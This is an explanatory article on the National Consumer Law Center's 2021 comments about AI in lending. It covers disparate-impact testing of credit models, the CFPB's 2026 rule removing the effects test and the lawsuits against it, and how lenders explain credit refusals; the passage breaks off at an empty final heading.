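# The National Consumer Law Center's 2021 Comments on Artificial Intelligence in Financial Institutions

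## The regulators' request and NCLC's reply

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) is a Massachusetts nonprofit that has worked since 1969 on consumer law for people with low incomes, especially credit law. Its lawyers advise legal aid offices and government and private attorneys, publish treatises, and regularly send comments to federal agencies on consumer regulations. On 1 July 2021, it sent 22 pages of comments to five federal financial regulators that had asked the public how financial institutions use artificial intelligence (AI). Its main legal claim was that existing US laws against credit discrimination apply whatever tool a lender uses to reach a decision, and that regulators should enforce them against AI models as they had against older methods.

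The five regulators ("the agencies") divide the field between them:

- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks.
- The Federal Reserve Board supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System.
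- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer finance law at the larger banks and credit unions, and at many companies that are not banks, such as mortgage servicers and debt collectors.
- The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises federal credit unions.

### The request for information

The agencies announced their request for information (RFI) on 29 March 2021. NCUA's *Agencies Seek Wide Range of Views* (2021) invited replies from financial institutions, trade associations, consumer groups and others. The full text appeared two days later in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An RFI gathers facts and views but does not propose a rule. The agencies wanted to learn how institutions use and control AI, and whether clarification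 from the regulators would help them use it safely and lawfully. The original deadline was 1 June, but commenters objected that this left too little time for such a technical subject, and the agencies extended it to 1 July in a second Federal Register notice on 24 May. NCLC filed its comments on the last day.

The agencies described six uses of AI: credit decisions, fraud detection, customer service, risk management, text analysis and cybersecurity. They thought AI could make underwriting faster, cheaper and more accurate, and could extend credit to people who might not have obtained it under traditional methods. They thought many of the risks were common to any bank system, such as cyber attacks or dependence on outside suppliers, but they singled out three challenges.

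Among other topics, the agencies asked about explainability, meaning how far people can tell how a model turns inputs into outputs. They distinguished between explaining how a model works overall and explaining how it reached one result. A bank's managers need the overall explanation to judge how the model will behave in new conditions. An applicant who wants to know why the bank said no needs an explanation of that particular result. The agencies also asked about the limits of "post-hoc" methods, which interpret a model's outputs rather than its design.

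Another concern was the use of data. An AI model finds patterns in its training data, often without human context, so it generally reflects the limitations of those data, and the agencies warned that it may amplify any bias in them. The last concern was dynamic updating, because some models keep changing as new data arrive. The model in use may then differ a good deal from the one an independent reviewer approved, and the thresholds the bank chose to monitor it may no longer be meaningful. The agencies added that a model that stays fixed while the economy changes can go wrong in a similar way.

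Seventeen questions followed.

| Theme | Questions | What the agencies asked |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 1–3 | How institutions manage models they cannot fully explain, what post-hoc methods can do, and which uses suffer most |
| Data | 4–5 | How institutions control data quality, and where alternative data work particularly well |
| Overfitting | 6 | How institutions deal with models that have learned quirks of the training data |
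| Cybersecurity | 7 | What threats to AI institutions have found, and what controls they use |
| Dynamic updating | 8 | How institutions check that a changing model still works as intended |
| Community institutions | 9 | What particular difficulties they face |
| Third parties | 10 | How institutions manage the risks of AI that another company built |
| Fair lending | 11–15 | How to test credit models against the law, how to reduce discrimination, how far model risk management helps, and how to give reasons for a refusal |
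| Other matters | 16–17 | Further uses of AI, and benefits or risks to customers |

In most of the first ten questions, the regulators ask institutions about their own practices. A consumer group can add little on that subject, especially NCLC, which complains that it cannot see inside the models.

### The law behind the argument

NCLC relied mainly on three statutes and one regulation, all of which the agencies had listed in an appendix to the RFI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds that include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public benefits. Regulation B, which the CFPB now writes, implements ECOA. Both require a creditor that refuses an application to send an adverse action notice, which gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for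 them. The Fair Housing Act (FHA) forbids discrimination in housing, including mortgage lending and housing advertisements, and its protected classes include people with disabilities and families with children. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs companies that compile reports on people, such as credit bureaus and tenant screening firms, and gives consumers the right to see their files and dispute errors.

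Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, whether or not the motive is prejudice. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected class from a facially neutral policy, and it is unlawful if the policy serves no legitimate business interest or if a less harmful practice would serve that interest equally well. A lender's model that leaves out race can still produce a disparate impact, because other variables can act as proxies for it. In 2021, NCLC treated it as settled that ECOA and the FHA prohibit both kinds of discrimination. The CFPB abandoned that position for ECOA in 2026, when it removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

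### The letter

Six NCLC attorneys wrote the comments: Odette Williamson, Jeremiah Battle, Chi Chi Wu, Ariel Nelson, Kyra Taylor and Andrew Pizor. After discussing the meaning of "artificial intelligence", they described how government policy had once sanctioned redlining, the denial of credit to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there, and how weak regulation had later let high-cost lenders concentrate in the same places. They cited a study from North Carolina in which Black neighbourhoods had three times as many payday loan shops per head as white ones. This history matters to their argument because lenders train their models on the records it produced, and a model that predicts those records well may repeat the same disparities.

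The authors then argued that fair lending law already provides the means to control AI in lending, and criticised the CFPB for having been too lenient with Upstart, an online lender that uses AI. The middle of the letter covers the ways models affect consumers. In marketing, the authors feared that creditors would steer vulnerable people towards expensive loans. They cited the federal housing department's 2019 charge against Facebook, which alleged that the company's advertising system could keep housing advertisements from protected groups even when the advertiser had not asked for that. The letter then discusses underwriting and pricing, followed by software that estimates house values. The authors mostly asked for more research on this software, since few academics had looked at race as well as accuracy. A long part on tenant screening follows, though this falls outside banking itself.

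The comments acknowledged that AI could lower costs and make underwriting more efficient, that targeted advertising may suit some customers, and that new kinds of data could help people with little or no credit history at the bureaus. They also accepted that automated underwriting may reduce refusals for protected classes. A footnote cited a 2002 newspaper report that an electronic system at Freddie Mac, the mortgage finance company, had produced a net gain of 29 per cent in loan approvals for minority groups. The concession about refusals shaped the rest of the case, because the comments went on to argue that the main danger from AI for many consumers was now discriminatory pricing.

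NCLC answered only one of the 17 questions by number, Question 15, on how to state the reasons for refusing credit when a lender uses AI. It replied that Regulation B was already clear. Much of its remaining argument relates to the other fair lending questions without citing them.

The letter closes with six recommendations. NCLC asked the agencies to:

1. review in depth how financial institutions use AI, including whether they comply with fair lending and consumer protection law;
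2. issue detailed guidance on how fair lending law applies to AI, including machine learning;
3. require institutions to test their models routinely, so that the outputs are fair, statistically sound and accurate in predicting risk or meeting some other valid objective;
4. ensure that institutions produce models that are explainable, non-discriminatory and lawful;
5. consult consumer advocates, civil rights organisations and affected communities while building the regulatory framework;
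6. require institutions to share as much as possible about how their models work, with the public as well as with regulators, so that outsiders can assess discriminatory impact.

Examiners could already review a bank's models, and the agencies could already write guidance. Compulsory testing and public disclosure would require much more of lenders, and NCLC did not explain how disclosure would fit with the trade secrecy claims it described elsewhere in the letter.

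NCLC also signed two joint letters of the same date. In one, NCLC and 22 other consumer, community, housing and small business groups called for independent fair lending assessments of AI models, among other things. In the other, which ran to 45 pages, a civil rights coalition of 44 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Fair Housing Alliance, answered the RFI's questions by number. Since NCLC signed those answers, little can be inferred about its views from the fact that its own letter skips most of the questions. Several of NCLC's six recommendations match passages in the coalition's letter almost word for word, and it seems right to read the three submissions as one campaign rather than three independent opinions.

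### What counts as AI

NCLC first complained, correctly, that the agencies never defined artificial intelligence. Their Federal Register text gave a circular definition of an "AI approach" as a tool, model, process or application that employs AI technology in some form. The agencies defined chatbots, structured data and alternative data, but neither defined AI nor asked commenters to. NCLC thought the omission did harm but called it understandable, since a White House science council had found in 2016 that practitioners had no agreed definition.

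NCLC reasoned that outsiders cannot tell what a product contains, because companies use "AI", "machine learning" and "algorithm" interchangeably and disclose little about what they have built. Many people assume that anything called AI must be accurate and unbiased, so a company can gain that reputation just by using the label. A bank examiner may at least check whether a model predicts anything. NCLC saw no supervisor for businesses outside financial services, such as tenant screening firms, and it wanted consumers to be able to seek redress for what it called "faux" AI.

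NCLC also objected that AI is often confused with alternative data. Alternative data are the information being analysed, such as the cash flow through a bank account, while AI is a method of analysis. A lender can put cash flow data into a traditional scorecard, or apply machine learning to credit bureau files alone. The distinction matters because data and methods fail in different ways. An earlier NCLC study had found the files of four data brokers full of errors, which no method of analysis can correct. The agencies had avoided this confusion by defining alternative data separately and noting that AI in credit decisions may use either traditional or alternative data.

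The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) was inconsistent about what poses a systemic risk to consumers. It named "AI and ML" in the copy it filed with the Federal Reserve, but "credit models using AI" in the copy on its website, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend.

Later events support the worry about exaggeration, though in the neighbouring securities market. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2025 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had brought at least eight enforcement actions related to AI in 2023 and 2024. In some, the SEC charged parties with making misleading statements about their purported use of AI. When the SEC examined about 30 investment advisers in 2023, it found that several had misrepresented their use of AI.

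But the SEC does not seem to have needed an agreed definition for any of this, only a false statement. A definition seems similarly unnecessary for discrimination. NCLC itself argued that the law covers a credit decision however the lender reaches it, and officials at the financial regulators told GAO that existing law generally applies whether or not a firm uses AI. The definition looks less important than its place at the start of the letter suggests. NCLC did not propose one or include one among its six requests, although the coalition letter it signed has a broad one in a footnote.

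NCLC's description of the technology is now more dated than its legal argument. It quoted AI Blindspot, a project hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that most algorithms called AI are "simple, imperfect models" prone to error. That description fits 2021, but the technology banks use has since changed. In December 2025, the OCC observed some banks using sophisticated models to improve credit underwriting, according to Reg Report's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC was saying by May 2026 that banks may consider extending generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, to material financial decisions.

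The OCC has since adopted a definition of sorts. In a framework for bank examiners, the OCC (2026) followed an executive order published that October and replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which it defined as whatever the existing federal statute calls AI, plus the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Anyone who shared NCLC's concern in 2021 will find this worse than no definition, because it includes the technology's promise in the meaning of the term. The framework's practical advice is better. The OCC suggested grading risk by the consequences of a failure, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than by the system's sophistication.

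### What became of the request

The five agencies do not appear to have issued a joint response to the comments. The work GAO described in 2025 was mostly done by single agencies. The CFPB had published two circulars on adverse action notices, in May 2022 and September 2023. The OCC had reviewed AI at seven large banks, but it began that review in 2019, before the RFI. The Federal Reserve had also conducted thematic reviews. Most of the regulators told GAO that their existing powers were generally sufficient for now. The NCUA was the exception because it cannot examine the outside companies that serve credit unions. Four years after the agencies had asked about explainability and adverse action notices, some industry representatives still wanted clearer expectations on both.

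The Treasury Department opened the next broad inquiry in June 2024 with its own request for information, which covered insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies as well as banks. The department reported on the subject in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*.

In April 2026 the OCC announced new guidance on model risk in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). It said that it, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, three of the five agencies that issued the 2021 RFI, would "in the near future" request information on model risk management, and in particular on banks' use of AI. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. The OCC also rescinded its 2011 guidance on model risk, which the agencies had listed in the 2021 RFI as relevant to AI, and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. In July 2026 the consultancy CRA still described the new request as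 planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The other two agencies, the NCUA and the CFPB, are not among those planning it, although the CFPB writes the regulation on which most of NCLC's letter depends.

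## Disparate impact and the testing of credit models

### The three-step test

Disparate impact suits disputes about software because it does not require proof of a discriminatory motive. The National Consumer Law Center divided the legal test into three steps: whether a practice causes disproportionate harm, whether it serves a legitimate business interest, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

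Applying the disparate impact test to AI, NCLC said that a lender has no legitimate reason to use an underwriting model that disadvantages a protected class and does not predict credit quality. It added that even if the model does predict credit quality, a more traditional credit assessment may be a less discriminatory alternative.

That leaves much to work out. Suppose, for example, that a lender uses Model A and its analysts have also built Model B.

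| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group 1 | 60% | 59% |
| Approval rate, group 2 | 45% | 52% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Defaults among approved borrowers | 4.0% | 4.1% |

Which models count as doing disproportionate harm depends on the minimum approval ratio the regulator sets. Only Model A fails at a minimum of 0.8, but both models fail at 0.9. The result can also depend on whether the regulator compares approvals or refusals. Model A refuses group 2 at 1.38 times the rate of group 1, and Model B does so at 1.17 times the rate.

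Model A will probably pass the business-interest step if it predicts default, even if its disparities are large. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025), which opposed the later proposal to remove disparate impact, accepted that ordinary credit scores are lawful because they predict delinquency. It also cited research from July 2025 in which the median score was 743 for white people and 604 for Black people. With a gap that wide, a traditional score seems unlikely to be the fairer alternative. It could still be fairer than a particular AI model, but a lender can find out only by running both on the same applicants.

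The comparison with Model B is harder. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) reproduces the official commentary that applied until that year. A creditor could keep a harmful practice if the practice met a legitimate business need that could not "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. Model B has one more default per thousand loans. A lender would argue that it therefore does not meet the need "as well", while a claimant would argue that the difference is too small to matter given the word "reasonably".

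Which model earns the lender more depends on the size of each group as well as the default rates. With 1,000 applicants in each group, Model A makes 1,050 loans, of which 42 default, and Model B makes 1,110, of which about 45.5 default. Model B therefore adds roughly 56 good loans and 3.5 defaults, so it earns more unless a default costs over 16 times what a good loan brings in. If group 1 instead has 900 applicants and group 2 has 100, the same percentages give 583 loans under Model B and 585 under Model A. Model B also has slightly more defaults, so it earns the lender slightly less.

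The 2021 letter does not specify a metric or threshold for disproportionate harm, or an acceptable loss of accuracy. NCLC wanted the agencies to make creditors adopt less discriminatory alternatives, but did not say how hard a creditor must look for one. This is a serious gap because a developer can train many versions of a model, and a determined search will often find one that narrows the disparity with a small loss of accuracy.

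### How neutral variables become proxies

Several variables can together act as a proxy for race. Suppose a model receives each applicant's postcode, the school they attended and some record of their online shopping. Each variable may correlate only loosely with race, but the combination may indicate it quite well.

A credit model can learn to use variables that identify a group without being instructed to, because its training rewards whatever improves its predictions. As the National Consumer Law Center explained in 2025, people with little family wealth are less able to absorb a job loss or an illness, and their payment records reflect this. If one group has less wealth because of past discrimination, a combination of variables that identifies the group will also help to predict default. Removing the postcode may then achieve little, because the remaining variables contain much of the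 same information.

In 2021 NCLC went further and said that, given enough data, almost any input can correlate with a protected characteristic. This is probably right, but it doesn't mean lenders should exclude every such input. Income correlates with race, and few people would want lenders to ignore it. It is more useful to ask whether a variable helps predict repayment in a way that a less harmful variable could not. The lender can't learn this from the correlation alone and has to build and compare alternative models.

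### The evidence on pricing

NCLC's claim that discriminatory pricing had become the primary risk for many consumers rested on two economic studies. In *Predictably Unequal?* (October 2020), Andreas Fuster and three co-authors compared an older prediction technology with a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. According to the passage NCLC quoted, the random forest predicted defaults more accurately and accepted more applicants on average. But the share who benefited was roughly 10 percentage points higher among white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers than among Black and white Hispanic borrowers, among whom about as many lost as benefited. The random forest also gave some minority groups higher interest rates, which varied more from one borrower to another.

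This is good evidence for NCLC's concern, and it supports the suggestion that an older method may sometimes be the less discriminatory choice. But the random forest was the better predictor, so a lender could easily show a business interest in using it. A legal challenge would then depend on finding a reasonable alternative, which is the part of the test where the letter is least helpful.

The other study is weaker support. *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era*, a 2019 working paper by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues, found that fintech lenders still discriminated in pricing, but less than other lenders, which hardly shows that algorithms made pricing worse. NCLC added that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on mortgages for buying a home and 3.6 more on refinancing, or about $237 and $108 a year on a $300,000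 loan. The extra charges came to 11.5 per cent of lenders' average profit per loan. NCLC gave these figures straight after its sentence about fintech lenders but did not specify whether they describe those firms or mortgage lenders in general.

When NCLC returned to the subject in December 2025, it cited the same two studies and the same figures. Its recommendation that lenders routinely test models for price discrimination does not depend on the stronger claim. Lenders cannot detect price discrimination from approval rates, because Model B could approve 52 per cent of group 2 and still overcharge them. They would have to compare the interest rates of borrowers who carry similar risk.

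### What lenders would have to test

Besides routine tests of fairness and soundness, the National Consumer Law Center wanted lenders to keep monitoring their models for discrimination, to catch drift. Model B's ratio of 0.88 describes only the applicants on whom the lender measured it. The ratio can fall unintentionally if a recession changes who applies or if the lender retrains the model. Lenders would also have to evaluate their data sources, including those their suppliers use.

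The 23 groups behind the shorter joint letter went further and asked for independent assessments of both a model's design and the way the institution uses it. Institutions would have to keep the data, code and other records that an assessor needs to check for disparate impact and accuracy. These records are needed because nobody can reconstruct past decisions from a model that has since changed.

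The groups also wanted regulators to count discrimination as a form of "model risk". Banks already had to manage the risk that a faulty model would lose them money. Under the wider definition, a model that discriminated would count as faulty even if it was profitable. The joint letter partly filled the gap in NCLC's own submission by asking the regulators to explain the metrics and methods they would use to judge compliance, though it left the choice of metrics to them.

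LendingClub, an online lender that used such models, saw merit in this approach. In its December 2020 response to a separate CFPB inquiry, it said that disparate impact deals with algorithmic discrimination because lenders must address discriminatory outcomes whatever their cause. The National Consumer Law Center later attached this response to the 2025 comments.

### The CFPB removes the effects test

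On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". That November, the CFPB proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B and changing the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) adopted the proposal unchanged. The CFPB published the rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July.

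Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. The National Consumer Law Center notes in its article on the rule that lenders still may not design or apply neutral criteria as proxies "with the intention" of favouring or disfavouring a protected group. This exception does little about machine learning, because a model can find a proxy that nobody at the lender intended or noticed.

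The CFPB's argument starts from the wording of ECOA, which forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and when this reading fits the statute's purpose. The Court found such wording in the FHA, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. In 2005 a plurality of the justices had found it in the employment age discrimination statute, which covers actions that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status. ECOA has no comparable phrase. The CFPB compared ECOA's wording to a different clause of the age statute, which simply bans discrimination because of age. Both the plurality and the dissent in 2005 thought that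 clause did not cover disparate impact.

NCLC replied that ECOA's wording does support disparate impact claims. In *Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law, the Supreme Court described barriers that discriminate "on the basis of" race, and NCLC argued that Congress deliberately copied the phrase into ECOA three years later. This argument is not very persuasive because, as the CFPB pointed out, the Court in *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" without apparent distinction. NCLC itself conceded that ECOA lacks the "adversely affect" wording.

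Some opponents of the rule had a better textual argument, based on the FHA's section on mortgage lending, which forbids lenders to discriminate because of race in making loans available or in the terms they offer. That section does not refer to effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answered that the Court had barely explained this conclusion and had relied on an older case about a school aid statute, in which a neighbouring clause referred to effects. ECOA has no such clause. A court could accept this distinction, but then two federal bans on lending discrimination would have similar wording and different meanings.

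The history favours NCLC more clearly. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve put the effects test into Regulation B the next year, and it stayed there until 2026. Bills to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. By the CFPB's own account, Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976, so the Senate committee was describing a text that Congress was about to pass again. This weakens the objection, made by supporters of the new rule, that the committee was writing two years after Congress had passed the operative words.

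The case law supports NCLC less than its comments suggested. NCLC described decades of uniform decisions, but its footnotes include Sixth and D.C. Circuit decisions that only assumed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. Commenters on the rule identified one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, that had directly decided the question. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges must reach their own view of what a statute means and need not accept the CFPB's reading or the Federal Reserve's earlier one.

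The two sides also disagreed about how disparate impact affects lenders. The CFPB was concerned that lenders would set policies with protected characteristics in mind to avoid liability, and would give up innovations whose effects they could not foresee. One policy group called the first practice racial balancing and thought it unconstitutional. A lender that picks Model B because it narrows a racial gap is doing something like this, though Model B then applies the same rule to every applicant. Opponents of the rule replied that the CFPB had given no examples of the harm, and that credit applicants do not compete for a fixed number of places. The latter point is mostly true, but group 1's approval rate does fall by one percentage point in the example.

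An industry commenter complained that examiners had measured disparate impact inconsistently and that credit unions could not predict the results. The complaint has some merit, since even NCLC, which wanted vigorous testing, did not propose a measure. Other industry commenters asked for assurance that they could keep estimating the demographic make-up of their applicants, because other laws would still require them to look at outcomes. Commenters also warned that AI made disparate impact more necessary, but the CFPB's general answer to policy arguments was that "policy cannot override the law".

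### The lawsuits

Four organisations sued over the rule in the federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026. Two are non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy. The other two sell fair lending tests: BLDS provides statistical analysis, and SolasAI makes software that detects and reduces bias in credit models. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the two companies allege that they have lost work because lenders now want less testing. This is some evidence that lenders test less when the law stops requiring it, although the companies have an interest in saying so and need to show harm in order to sue.

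Besides the arguments from text and history, the plaintiffs allege that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, that it skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, had no lawful authority to issue the rule. If they win only on one of these other grounds, the court could strike down the rule without deciding whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

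The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case went on. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), Judge Beryl Howell set a schedule in which written arguments end on 12 January 2027, so a ruling on the merits before then is unlikely. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well hold that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. That forecast seems reasonable given the statute's text.

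On 29 October 2026, NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, also sued in the federal court in Massachusetts on behalf of the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations. The plaintiffs challenge the same three parts of the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reported for NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Odette Williamson, who co-wrote the 2021 letter, said that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways" in AI-enhanced financial products. With cases in two federal circuits, the courts could reach conflicting answers.

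### What remains of the test

The three steps still apply to home loans under the FHA. They cover mortgages for buying a home, other loans secured by a home, and loans for home repairs and improvements. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but the National Consumer Law Center argues that claims would survive a repeal because the Supreme Court based them on the statute.

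For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, protection against disparate impact depends largely on state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. Every state except Mississippi has some statute against credit discrimination, but not all of these statutes cover unintentional harm. Where state law doesn't cover it, a car lender that has built both models may now keep Model A unless someone proves that the lender meant to discriminate or persuades a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

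The rule also left a gap in the requirement that credit models be statistically sound. In 2021 NCLC wrote as though Regulation B applied this requirement to every credit scoring system, but in its 2025 comments it explained that the requirement covers only systems that take age into account. Disparate impact had filled the gap for other models, because a lender had to show that a model with unequal results served a business need. NCLC asked the CFPB to extend the soundness requirement to all underwriting tools if it removed the effects test, but the CFPB did not do so. Lenders have their own reason to want accurate models, since they lose money on bad loans, but they have much less reason to correct a model that overcharges people who will repay.

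## Explaining a refusal of credit

When the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B in 2026, it did not change section 1002.9, which requires creditors to explain why they refused credit. The National Consumer Law Center listed adverse action notices among the parts of the regulation that the new rule did not change. Question 15 in the 2021 RFI was also about these notices.

In the Federal Register, the agencies asked "what approaches can be used to identify the reasons for taking adverse action" when a lender uses AI, and whether Regulation B was clear enough about the statement of reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replied that "no further clarity is needed". It said that if a model is too opaque to yield specific and accurate reasons, the lender must re-engineer it. NCLC did not suggest an approach for finding the reasons, and said only that lenders must use one that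 complies with ECOA.

### What a notice must contain

Besides explaining refusals of new applications, creditors must give reasons when they close an account, worsen the terms of an existing one or refuse to raise a credit limit, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a policy statement for the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. But an applicant who accepts a loan at a high rate usually gets no statement of reasons under ECOA, so the notices do little about discriminatory pricing.

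Regulation B and its official commentary require a creditor to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. If a lender refuses an applicant mainly because its model penalised a high credit card balance and a recent change of job, it must give those as its reasons.

| Reason given in the notice | Acceptable? |
|---|---|
| "You did not reach our minimum score" | No. Regulation B specifically rules this out. |
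| "You do not meet our lending policy" | No. Regulation B also rules out general references to internal standards or policies. |
| "Insufficient income", ticked as the nearest entry on the official sample form | No. The lender must name the factors it used. |
| "High credit card balance" | No. The lender has left out another principal reason. |
| "High credit card balance; recent change of job" | Yes, even if the applicant cannot see why changing jobs matters. |

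The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit bureau score to disclose up to four or five key factors behind that score. These factors do not replace the reasons that ECOA requires.

Under the commentary, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. NCLC wrote that consumers are entitled to know how lenders use their information as well as which information they use. It was therefore asking for something new, even though it insisted that the existing rules were sufficient.

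### Why the law requires reasons

NCLC took two purposes for explaining a refusal from the Senate committee's 1976 report on the ECOA amendments. One is to educate refused applicants about where they fell short, so they can make a better application next time. If the lender relied on wrong information, they can correct the mistake.

The other is to expose or deter discrimination. NCLC thought that many notices taken together might reveal a pattern, which could help fair housing organisations decide which test cases to bring. The committee also believed creditors would be discouraged from discriminating only if they knew they had to explain their decisions.

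The educational purpose applies to AI as much as to older methods, but deterrence seems weaker. A loan officer in 1976 who refused a woman because of her sex would have had to invent another reason and put it in writing. A lender whose model uses a proxy for sex can send a truthful notice that mentions only the applicant's job history, and may not know that anything is wrong.

A truthful notice can still help applicants look for discrimination. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in underwriting. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), a digital rights group that also answered the RFI, pointed out that claimants under the Fair Housing Act must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. They can start with the factors named in a notice.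 However, one notice doesn't show how the lender treated anyone else, so an organisation would have to collect many notices from applicants to find a pattern.

### How lenders find the reasons

In a notice, the lender has to explain one decision rather than the whole model. Card balances may be the most important factor across all applicants but have played no part in a particular refusal.

A lender using a traditional scorecard can easily explain a refusal because each factor has its own points, so the lender can see which factors lost the applicant the most. Many machine learning models do not assign separate points to each factor because the effect of one factor depends on the others. After building such a model, lenders can apply an explanation method, such as varying the inputs and recording how the score changes.

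Suppose an applicant with no problems would score 700. A high card balance costs 40 points. A short credit history costs nothing by itself, and neither does a recent job change, but together they cost 60. An applicant with all three problems scores 600, and the lender's pass mark is 650. There are several ways to attribute the 100 lost points:

- **Removing one factor at a time.** If the applicant had a normal balance, the score would rise by 40. With a longer history it would rise by 60, because the job change costs nothing without the short history. With a stable job it would also rise by 60.
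- **Shapley values.** This method, which comes from game theory, starts with the problem-free application and adds the factors one by one, in every possible order. Each factor's value is the average of its effects. Three factors have six possible orders. The balance costs 40 in all of them. The short history costs 60 in the three orders where it follows the job change and nothing in the other three, so its average is 30. The same is true of the job change.
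- **Adding each factor alone.** The balance costs 40 and the other two factors cost nothing.

| Method | High balance | Short history | Job change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one factor at a time | 40 | 60 | 60 | 160 |
| Shapley values | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Adding each factor alone | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The high balance is the largest factor under Shapley values and the smallest when the lender removes one factor at a time. These figures are all correct, but each method measures something different. Only Shapley values add up to the 100 points the applicant lost.

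A lender could avoid this problem by listing all three factors, but that is harder when a model uses hundreds of variables. The official commentary does not set a number of reasons, but it says that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender then has to leave some out, and the method it chooses affects which ones.

The choice matters to the applicant too. Someone whose notice names only the card balance might pay off the card, reach 640 and be turned down again. If they kept their job until it no longer counted as recent, they would reach 660 and pass. Removing one factor at a time leads to better advice in this case.

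But it can also fail badly. Suppose instead that applicants lose 60 points for a short history, a job change, or both. For an applicant with both, removing either factor alone doesn't change the score, so this method gives each factor zero and the notice would omit them. Shapley values still give them 30 each.

### Is the regulation clear enough?

NCLC was right that the duty to explain a refusal is clear. A lender that cannot find out why its model rejected an applicant cannot send a lawful notice, and Regulation B makes no exception for complicated technology. Deciding what counts as a principal reason is harder, and the regulation gives less guidance on this than NCLC suggested.

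The official commentary accepts several methods of choosing reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. For example, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. These two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Both require each factor to have its own points, as it does in a scorecard, but the short history in the example has none.

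Explanations may also be inaccurate. Thirty factors have over a billion possible combinations, so software often estimates Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. The CFPB noted in a footnote to the 2022 circular that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate these approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The Center for Democracy & Technology considered post-hoc explanations less reliable than explanations designed into a system. It opposed using AI for credit assessments unless lenders could readily explain the system's design and use of data.

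Re-engineering the model, as NCLC demanded, would solve much of this. If a lender restricts its model so that each factor adds or subtracts points independently, all three methods in the table give the same answer. However, the model would lose some accuracy. In the example, the lender would have to deduct perhaps 30 points for a short history and 30 for a job change, and would underrate people who have only one of these problems. A reliable explanation might be worth that loss, but NCLC did not discuss the trade-off.

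### Calls for guidance

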